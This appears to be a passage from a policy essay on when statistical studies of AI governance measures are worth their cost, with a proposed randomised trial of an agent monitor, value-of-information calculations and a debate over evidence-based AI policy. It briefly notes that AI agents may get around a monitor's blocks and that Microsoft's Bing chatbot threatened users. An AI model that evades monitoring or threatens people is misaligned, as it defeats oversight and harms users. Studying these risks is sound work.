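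A monitor that records accidents only where it is in use could look harmful because it finds more of them there. It should therefore record what agents do in both groups of customers from the first day, but block actions in only one group. Reviewers who don't know which group a customer belongs to then read the records and customers' complaints, and decide which actions caused a loss. Blocking may not reduce losses, because an agent may find another way to do what the monitor blocked, and customers who trust the monitor may check their agents less carefully.

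If accidents happen once per 10,000 hours of agent use and the true reduction is 20%, each group needs about 3.5 million hours in the simplest case. Some customers will have several accidents with the same cause, so it would be safer to plan for twice as many hours, or about 5,300 agents running day and night in each group for eight weeks. A large developer should be able to do this. An estimated rate ratio of 0.8 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.94. To meet the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, the trial would have to run for about 14 weeks.

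An outside auditor hired under the accord could assign the groups at random, keep the list of who is in each, and publish the result even if the monitor turned out to be useless. The developer should register the outcome measure and the analysis plan before the trial starts.

The developer couldn't leave a customer or an outsider in serious danger for the sake of a comparison. It would have to step in whenever the monitor detected a grave threat in either group, so the trial would measure the effect on moderate accidents only. The trial would also estimate the effect of the monitor and not of the accord, since the developer might have built the monitor without signing the accord. To find out whether it would have, someone would have to interview its staff and read its plans from before September 2026.

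## When is a statistical study worth its extra cost?

The eight-week trial of a developer's monitor would be fairly cheap, because the developer could record most of the data automatically. Many other studies of governance measures would take years, and the 2024 commenter's doubt about the extra effort applies mainly to those. Economists deal with such doubts by estimating the value of information, which is how much learning something before a decision is expected to improve that decision. If a government would do the same thing whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision, however good its methods.

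### A worked case

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost companies $80 million a year. The government thinks the rule is equally likely to prevent $200 million of harm a year or none. Adopting it now is worth 0.5 × 200 − 80 = $20 million a year on average. If the government could find out for certain whether the rule works, it would adopt it only if it does. It would then gain $120 million a year half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $60 million. Perfect knowledge therefore adds $40 million a year, which is the most any study could be worth.

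Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the rule works. A favourable result raises the probability that the rule works from 50% to 80%, so adopting it is worth 0.8 × 200 − 80 = $80 million a year. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to 20%, and the government drops the rule because the rule would lose $40 million a year on average. The two results are equally likely, so the decision is now worth $40 million a year, which is $20 million more than without the study.

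| Source of evidence | Average value of the decision, per year | Added by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | – |
| Study that is right 60% of the time | $20 million | $0 |
| Expert panel that is right 70% of the time | $30 million | $10 million |
| Study that is right 80% of the time | $40 million | $20 million |
| Perfect knowledge | $60 million | $40 million |

The study that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because after an unfavourable result there would still be a 40% chance that the rule works. At 40%, the rule's expected benefit of $80 million equals its cost, so the government has no reason to change its mind. The better study is worth $10 million a year more than the expert panel, before counting its extra cost and delay.

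Evidence is valuable here only if it can move officials' confidence in the rule across that 40% threshold. If officials had started 90% sure that the rule works, an unfavourable result from the 80% study would leave them 69% sure. They would adopt the rule anyway, so the study would be a waste of money.

Most statistical studies are more likely to make one kind of error than the other. A study with 80% power and a 95% interval would miss a useful rule 20% of the time but wrongly find a significant benefit from a useless one only 2.5% of the time. Such a study would add $27 million a year. A study with 10% power would add nothing, because an insignificant result would lower the probability that the rule works only from 50% to 48%. If officials mistook "no significant effect" for "no effect", they would drop the rule after nearly every such study, and their decision would be worth only $5 million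 a year, less than if they had adopted the rule without any study.

A government can also ask the panel first and then decide whether to pay for the study. If the panel and the study make their mistakes independently, the 80% study adds only $2.4 million a year after a favourable panel, because the government was already likely to be right. After an unfavourable panel it adds $17.6 million a year, because it might stop the government from dropping a useful rule.

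### What studies cost

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected the costs of 76 evaluations of American foreign aid from fiscal year 2015. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* reports that the randomised trials had a median cost of $926,600, compared with $154,700 for the others.

Statistical work isn't always very expensive. Evaluations that estimated a programme's effect by any method had a median cost of $117,500, compared with $169,600 for those that didn't, which are the closest in the sample to case studies. The effect studies had a higher average cost, about $490,000 compared with $190,000, because a few of them were very expensive. The most expensive combined several methods, including a randomised trial, took four years and cost $2.2 million.

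Much of the money goes on collecting data. *Challenges in real-world impact evaluations* (Puri and Rathinam, 2019) examined 42 completed evaluations with comparison groups in developing countries. They cost $344,000 on average, including $134,000 for surveys. Researchers who can use existing records avoid most of this expense. GAO found that 11 of 34 evaluations of American HIV programmes had no outside costs because government staff did them with data they already had. A study based on the incident reports that AI companies must now file could be similarly cheap, though someone would still have to find out how much people used each product.

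Published prices for structured expert elicitation are hard to find, so the figures here are a rough guess. If nine experts each spent three days on their estimates at $1,500 a day, their fees would come to about $40,000, and the organisers' time might cost as much again. The work takes months rather than years. Saeri and colleagues, for example, collected their experts' estimates of AI risks in about three months.

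These figures come mostly from aid programmes, so an AI study could easily cost several times as much. Even so, the extra cost matters little when the stakes are as high as in the worked case. The median randomised trial costs about $770,000 more than the median for the other evaluations, and a study that adds $10 million a year recovers that in four weeks. If the rule had cost $800,000 a year and might have prevented $2 million of harm, the better study would add only $100,000 a year over the panel. It would take nearly eight years to pay for itself, so the government should ask the experts instead.

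### What delay costs

The commenter's claim that statistical work is slow is better supported. Data for Impact (2024) estimates that planning a study usually takes six months to a year or more. Puri and Rathinam compared planned and actual durations for 69 evaluations and found that researchers expected them to take 2.6 years on average, but they took 3.4. About three in ten were more than a year late. Average costs were closer to plan. The 42 completed evaluations came in $655 under budget on average, but the amounts varied a lot, and the 19 that cost less than $300,000 went over budget by an average of about $18,000.

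Some of the causes would be familiar to anyone studying AI rules. Governments postponed programmes or took longer than expected to agree to random assignment. In several studies, too few people took up the programme to provide a large enough sample, and the researchers had to find ways to recruit more. One team designed its study without accounting for a similar programme that already covered the whole state.

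The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced a similar choice between slow and fast evidence about toxic chemicals. The traditional test of long-term toxicity follows rodents for two years, while a newer one measures changes in gene activity after five days. EPA (2023) compares the two by estimating how much each test would reduce the expected cost of the agency's decision, accounting for people's exposure while the agency waits, and subtracting the price of testing. EPA reports that the five-day test was most often the better choice under the scenarios it considered. The agency developed the faster assessment, so it had an interest in the answer, but its reasoning is sound, because a less certain result can be worth more if it arrives in time to prevent harm.

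Speed should matter even more for AI than for chemicals, because AI systems change while researchers study them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have improved further since. If the length of the tasks agents can complete tripled every year, agents at the end of a 3.4-year study would handle tasks about 40 times as long as at the start, and would probably have different accidents.

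Suppose the study's advantage over the panel is worth $10 million a year when the study begins but halves every year as the technology changes, and the government can use the result only once the study is finished. An eight-week trial would then be worth about $13 million in total, a one-year study about $7 million, and a 3.4-year study only about $1.4 million, which is less than the most expensive evaluation in GAO's sample cost.

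Not all results go out of date so quickly. A trial of a monitor that stops agents from deleting files may reveal little about the next generation of agents, which could find ways around the monitor. The effect of making companies report accidents to their investors depends more on how managers and shareholders behave, which changes slowly. The American mining data end in 2013 but are still a reasonable guide to what such a rule might do. Researchers can also repeat a short trial with each new model, and later rounds should cost less because the system for assigning customers and recording accidents already exists.

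### Should governments wait for evidence?

Governments often have to decide on AI rules before much evidence exists, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Their review makes no policy recommendations, but the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Some risk management frameworks require particular safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

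*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they pursue "highly committal policy". That doesn't mean governments should do nothing in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) looks at ways to produce better evidence, including transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

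Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply to the 2024 article that demanding evidence can make it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, so the public record leaves out much of what went wrong. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. For years, tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

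Casper and colleagues also warn that a lack of accidents can give false comfort. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about one time in 20. Several years without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the risk is small.

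The disagreement shrinks once Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or pay for an independent risk assessment. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence.

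The worked case supports this point. Each percentage point of accuracy above 60% is worth $1 million a year to the government. Incident reporting that made a later study right 80% of the time instead of 70% would be worth $10 million a year, even if the reporting itself never prevented an accident.

Their claim that process rules cost little is less well supported. They argue that major developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items on the list, but a promise doesn't show how much compliance costs, and smaller developers may have made no such promises. Process rules also don't automatically produce evidence. New York City's hiring law is a process rule, but researchers found few published audits. If a disclosure law isn't enforced, researchers can be left with a biased sample of companies that chose to comply.

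*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), a post by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, similarly argues that even if today's safety tests were worthless, governments could still require developers to analyse risks and report on them. It also compares AI to Mount St Helens, which erupted in 1980. Geologists had expected an eruption although the volcano had been quiet for over a century. The comparison shows that experts can sometimes foresee a disaster without a record of similar ones at the same place, but geologists could learn from eruptions of other volcanoes, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe anywhere.

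Most of this dispute is about evidence that a risk exists, but a government also needs to know whether its rule would reduce that risk. In the worked case, the 50% chance that the rule prevents $200 million of harm might come from a 70% chance that the danger is real and a 70% chance that the rule would work if it is. Waiting for the first serious accident would settle whether the danger is real, but only after great harm, and it would reveal little about whether the rule would work.

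### Adopting a rule in a form that can be evaluated

A government could study a rule while introducing it. It could require a randomly chosen half of the companies to follow the rule for three years, then extend it to everyone or drop it. During the trial, the rule's expected value would be $10 million a year, compared with $20 million if every company followed it and nothing if the government delayed it until a study was finished.

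The table shows the total expected value of different plans in the worked case, depending on how soon changes in the technology make the rule irrelevant. The study takes three years and is right 80% of the time, while the panel reports almost immediately. The figures leave out the cost of the research, which is small by comparison.

| Plan | Rule relevant for 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
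| Adopt the rule everywhere without research | $60 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Follow the expert panel | $90 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Wait for a study of a similar rule in another country | $0 | $80 million | $280 million |
| Apply the rule to half the companies, then follow the study | $30 million | $110 million | $310 million |
| Ask the panel, adopt the rule if it approves, run the half-and-half trial if it doesn't | $75 million | $153 million | $347 million |

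Waiting is a poor choice in all three columns. It becomes better than following the expert panel only if the rule stays relevant for more than 12 years, which is a long time in AI. The trial becomes better than following the panel after nine years. Over five or ten years, the best plan is to use the panel to decide whether a trial is necessary, though over five years this is barely better than following the panel. A government may find it hard to defend imposing a rule that its own experts doubt, even on half the companies. It could start with a tenth of them, which would cost less but give a less precise result.

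Whoever drafts a rule has to plan its evaluation, because some of the data can't be recovered later. US State Department officials told GAO that they often start programmes quickly in response to events, which makes it difficult to collect data beforehand. Fewer than a third of the department's evaluations used indicators with a baseline or other established criteria. AI laws that follow a scandal will have the same problem unless incident reporting is already in place. Legislators should also write down whom the rule covers, when coverage starts, and which outcome will count as success.

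A study is more likely to affect policy if the rule it evaluates has an expiry date. If a permanent rule would take years of political effort to repeal, it will probably stay even after a good study finds that it prevents no accidents. A rule that lapses after four years unless legislators renew it forces them to look at the evidence. However, companies may spend less on compliance if they expect the rule to lapse, so the study could understate what a permanent rule would achieve.

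This approach works best when a mistake is cheap to reverse. If the rule costs $80 million a year and turns out to be useless, applying it everywhere for three years wastes $240 million. If companies had to spend $800 million on equipment at the start, repealing the rule wouldn't recover any of that money, so the government would have more reason to study the question first.

Some harms can't be reversed. Once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. A government that expects grave harm of this kind shouldn't exempt half the developers just to have a comparison group. It would have to act on expert judgment and revise the rule if later evidence warrants it.

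### Matching questions to methods

A statistical study is most useful when a measure affects hundreds of companies or thousands of customers and the harm is common enough to count. Higher stakes make accurate evidence more valuable without making a study more accurate. If every sum in the worked case were 100 times as large, perfect knowledge would be worth $4 billion a year, but a study that was right 60% of the time would still add nothing. The same problem applies to AI catastrophes, where the stakes are enormous but accident data can't bring anyone close to 80% accuracy.

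The stake also depends on how many governments could use the result. A World Bank blog post describes a distinction between evaluations that serve one organisation's decision and those that add to general knowledge, though its author doubts the distinction helps much. If ten governments faced the choice in the worked case, and the rule worked equally well in all ten, one study could be worth $100 million a year more than ten separate panels. No single government has a reason to pay for the benefit to the other nine, so an international funder might have to. CGD's *The World Bank Should Harness Evidence to Deliver Greater Impact* recommends that funders choose evaluations by their expected value of information.

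Case studies are better when the question is how an accident happened or whether a governance measure ever changed a decision inside a company. Expert elicitation suits urgent decisions and harms too rare for statistical analysis. It is also enough when the stakes are small or the technology will change before a study could finish.

| Question about AI governance | Main method | Why |
|---|---|---|
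| Does a monitor or other safeguard reduce moderate accidents among a developer's customers? | Short randomised trial, repeated for new models | Many customers, frequent accidents, and a result within months |
| Does enforcing a rule on hiring software reduce discrimination? | Inspections by lottery, with test applications | Thousands of employers, and the agency can't inspect them all at once anyway |
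| Should companies have to report AI accidents to investors? | Estimate from other industries, then a staggered start if enough companies are affected | The mining evidence is a useful starting point, and the result should stay relevant for years |
| Do state laws on companion chatbots reduce self-harm? | Expert estimates now, with data collection for a later comparison of states | Too few states have laws, and the effect on total hospital visits is probably small |
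| Do outside auditors make the leading developers safer? | Case studies with access to staff and records, plus expert estimates | Too few companies, and most are adopting auditors at the same time |
| Did a company's pledge ever delay a release? | Case study | The answer is in documents and people's memories, not in accident rates |
| Does strict liability reduce accidents with AI products? | Evidence from other industries, followed by studies of products with many manufacturers | The law applies to everyone in a country, but some product markets have enough firms to compare |
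| Would a measure prevent a catastrophe? | Structured expert elicitation, with tests of individual safeguards | Nobody can count the outcome, and waiting for data could be disastrous |
| Should developers have to report incidents? | Adopt the rule on judgment and check compliance | It probably costs little compared with its benefits, and later studies depend on it |
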